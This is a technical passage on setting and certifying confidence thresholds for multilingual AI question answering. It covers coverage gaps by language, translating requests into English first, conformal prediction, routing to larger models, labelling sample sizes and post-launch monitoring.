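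Yao and colleagues found the same loss of coverage in a much larger test on MASSIVE. They sent 1,000 requests in each of 51 languages to three commercial decision models, using a threshold of 0.9 throughout. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna answered 59% of the requests in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. For every model and language, at most 8.2% of the accepted answers were wrong. For example, gpt-6-luna correctly interpreted "hey siri what's the time" in all three languages, but its confidence was 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese.

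A developer can calculate how many right answers a threshold withholds:

share right but withheld = accuracy − coverage × (1 − error rate among accepted answers)

For gpt-6-luna in Swahili, this is 0.66 − 0.36 × (1 − 0.058), or about 32% of all requests. In English it is 22%.

ECE did not show this problem. For gpt-6-luna, ECE in every language was within 1.8 points of the English value. A model can be equally well calibrated in two languages and still be less sure in one of them, so a report on a threshold should give coverage by language as well as ECE.

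The gap also appears when the non-English text is original rather than translated. Native speakers of 16 African languages wrote requests, which people then translated into English. Counting only requests they got right in both languages, the three models accepted the English versions 25 to 33 points more often.

### Translating the question into English first

Yao and colleagues also had a language model translate every request into English before passing it to the decision model. The table shows the results for Swahili at a threshold of 0.9.

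| Model | English coverage | Swahili coverage: original → translated | Swahili errors: original → translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 59% | 36% → 58% | 5.8% → 7.1% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 75% | 41% → 72% | 5.2% → 4.8% |
| Perplexity Decider | 78% | 48% → 76% | 4.0% → 6.1% |

Translation nearly closed the coverage gap, but two of the three models made more errors among the answers they accepted. When each language had its own threshold for a 5% error rate, English coverage was still 7 to 14 points above the average of the other languages, compared with 17 to 19 points without translation.

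MASSIVE is an unusually easy case for this method because its requests were originally written in English. The translator reproduced the English wording exactly in 18% of cases, but the gain remained without those cases. Factual questions also contain local names that a translator may get wrong, and the evidence on whether English helps models with local facts is mixed. Anyone who adds a translation step should therefore fit the threshold on translated questions and check it again.

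### Guaranteeing an error rate

If a threshold gives an error rate of exactly 5% on the labelled questions, the error rate on new questions will be above 5% about half the time, by chance. When Yao and colleagues fitted thresholds on 500 requests per language and tested them on another 500, the error rate was above 5% in about half of the cases, although it averaged 5.1% to 5.2%. With fewer labelled requests, the error rate can be much further above the target. gpt-6-luna's threshold for Norwegian, fitted on 83 labelled requests, was 0.42, and 9 of the 58 new answers it let through (16%) were wrong.

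A developer who needs more assurance can certify the threshold. One procedure starts at a very strict threshold and tests whether the labelled answers above it rule out a true error rate over 5%. If they do, it tries the next lower threshold, and it stops at the first failure. At 90% confidence, a threshold with no errors passes only if at least 45 answers lie above it, since a system with a 5% error rate would get 45 in a row right about 10% of the time (0.95⁴⁵ = 0.10). With 200 answers above the threshold, no more than 5 (2.5%) may be wrong. Certifying an error rate under 5% therefore requires a stricter threshold, which reduces coverage.

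With 300 labels per language, the procedure certified a threshold in 63% of cases for Microsoft's model, 55% for Perplexity's and 11% for gpt-6-luna. With 500 labels, the figures were 87%, 78% and 18%. Perplexity's model then answered 78% of the English requests and an average of 46% in the other languages, counting a language without a certified threshold as zero.

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of options that should contain the right one in, for example, 90% of cases. For each labelled question, the developer records 1 minus the probability of the right option, then finds the value q that 90% of these values do not exceed. For a new question, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 1 − q, which is 0.3 if q is 0.7. The system answers when the set contains exactly one option.

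The guarantee holds only for questions like the labelled ones. In Šuppa and Kopčan's XNLI test, sets fitted in English contained the right option in 90% to 92% of English cases, but only 65% to 76% of cases in Hindi, Swahili, Thai and Urdu. Fitting q separately in each language fixes this. Yao and colleagues did so and reached the 90% target in every language on average, but on MASSIVE the gap between English and the lowest language in the share of single-option sets grew from 30 points to 51. Part of this increase arose because gpt-6-luna rounded its probabilities to two decimals.

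Conformal prediction also does not limit the error rate among the questions a system answers. Suppose a system answers only when its prediction set contains a single option, which happens for 40 of 100 questions, and 10 of the 100 sets miss the right answer. If all 10 misses are single-option sets, a quarter of the system's answers are wrong, although the coverage guarantee holds. Meeting an error target for answered questions therefore requires a threshold fitted or certified on those answers.

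### Sending uncertain questions to a larger model

Some systems pass a low-confidence question to a larger model before they abstain. If the small model is overconfident in one language, it answers more questions in that language itself, including ones it gets wrong.

Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, tested what amounts to a single threshold for all languages, using three pairs of models in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. They ranked the small model's answers in all four languages together by confidence and sent the least confident half to the larger model. The share of questions sent on differed between languages by up to 30 percentage points. English had the lowest share in five of the nine combinations of task and model pair, Bangla in three and Urdu in one, so low-resource languages were not always sent to the larger model least. Sending on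 the same share from every language raised accuracy in English from 61.1% to 62.5% and lowered it in the others by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points.

On a set of knowledge and reasoning questions, small models' confidence was barely better than chance at finding the errors that the larger model would correct (AUROC 0.51). Each small model was wrong on at least 63% of the fifth of its answers in which it was most confident. All the models had 4 billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones may do better. A developer can check whether confidence helps by comparing confidence-based routing with sending the same number of questions to the larger model at random.

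### How many graded answers to collect

The number of accepted answers needed to estimate an accuracy p to within d points at 95% confidence is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

For an accuracy of 95% and a margin of 3 points, the number of answers needed is n = 3.84 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.03², or about 200. Only questions the system answers count, since declined questions provide no evidence about its error rate. Getting 200 answers therefore requires about 250 labelled questions in each language at 80% coverage, and about 340 at 60% coverage, as in Tamil with its own threshold. For a margin of 2 points at 80% coverage, about 570 labelled questions are needed.

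The formula is approximate when accuracy is close to 100%. If 10 of 200 accepted answers are wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 9%. The test would usually detect an error rate of 10%, since 20 wrong answers out of 200 imply a true rate of at least 6.6%, but it would often miss a rise from 5% to 7%.

The developer needs to fit the threshold on different questions from those used to check it. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, thresholds fitted on 50 labelled questions in the target language gave 93.7% accuracy on the remaining questions, against the 95% target. Accuracy was 94.7% with 200 questions and only 94.9% with 500. Fitting on 200 questions and checking on 250 takes 450 per language, or 4,500 for ten languages. If a developer can get only 250 in one language, it seems better to use a strict threshold fitted in another language in which the model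 is about as accurate, and to use all 250 for the check.

### One threshold, one per language or one per group

A system cannot always have the same error rate and the same coverage in every language. If a model can answer 95% of questions correctly in one language and 70% in another, it could answer 85% of the questions in the first without error. If it answers 85% of the questions in the second, at least 15 of every 85 answers will be wrong, however good its confidence scores are.

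| Choice | What it needs | What differs between languages |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all | Labels in English, plus a check in each language | Error rate and coverage |
| One per language, same error target | Labels in each language | Coverage (85% in English, 60% in Tamil) |
| One per language, same coverage | Confidence scores without labels, plus a check in each language | Error rate |
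| One per group of languages | Labels from each group, plus a check in each language | Some of both within a group |

For factual questions, setting the same error target in each language is usually best, because users often can't tell which answers are wrong. Tamil speakers then get fewer answers, so developers should put the most work into what happens after an abstention in the languages with the lowest coverage. A web search or a link to a local source would be more useful than just "I don't know". Equal coverage makes sense only where wrong answers do little harm.

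A single threshold can work if the developer first recalibrates the scores in each language. With a threshold of 0.75, the model would then answer only when it had at least a 75% chance of being right, in any language. The average error rate would still be higher in languages where the model is weaker, because more of its answers would be close to the threshold.

Sharing a threshold across a group of languages reduces the number of labeled answers needed, but resource level is an unreliable way to form the groups. In Yao and colleagues' study, the languages in the second-lowest of five resource classes trailed English by more than those in the lowest. Grouping languages by the accuracy and signed gap measured for the model in use is safer. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, the English threshold gave between 93.1% and 93.8% accuracy in German, Spanish, French, Russian, Chinese,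 Indonesian, Vietnamese and Malay, so one slightly higher threshold would probably suit all eight. Tamil would need its own threshold for a Qwen3.8 model, but for a Gemma 4 model it might share one with Arabic or Hindi.

### Monitoring after launch

Coverage is easy to monitor because it needs no grading. With 1,000 Swahili questions a week and 60% coverage, the weekly figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a fall of 5 points would stand out. But the error rate can rise with little change in coverage. In Tamil, it doubled while coverage fell only from about 85% to 80%. Graders therefore also need to check a sample of answers. In live use, they can sample only from questions the system answered, so 200 answers per language are enough at any coverage.

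The model can also change without notice. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna has no version number in its name, and when Yao and colleagues sent it the same requests on another day, about 6% of the decisions to accept or decline changed.

| Check in each language | How to do it | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Count answered and declined questions every week | It moves by more than about 5 points |
| Errors among answers given | Have speakers grade 200 sampled answers, collected over several weeks if traffic is low | The whole confidence interval lies above the target |
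| Right answers withheld | Grade the model's best guesses on 100 declined questions | The guesses are right more often than the threshold implies |
| Model version | Rerun a fixed set of questions after each update, and monthly if the provider does not name versions | Confidence or accuracy changes |
| Question mix | Compare the topics and the share of local questions with the test set | Users ask about subjects that the test set lacks |
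| Language handling | Count replies in the wrong language and questions assigned to the wrong threshold | Either becomes common |
| Translation step | Have speakers compare 50 questions with their translations | Names, dates or negations change |
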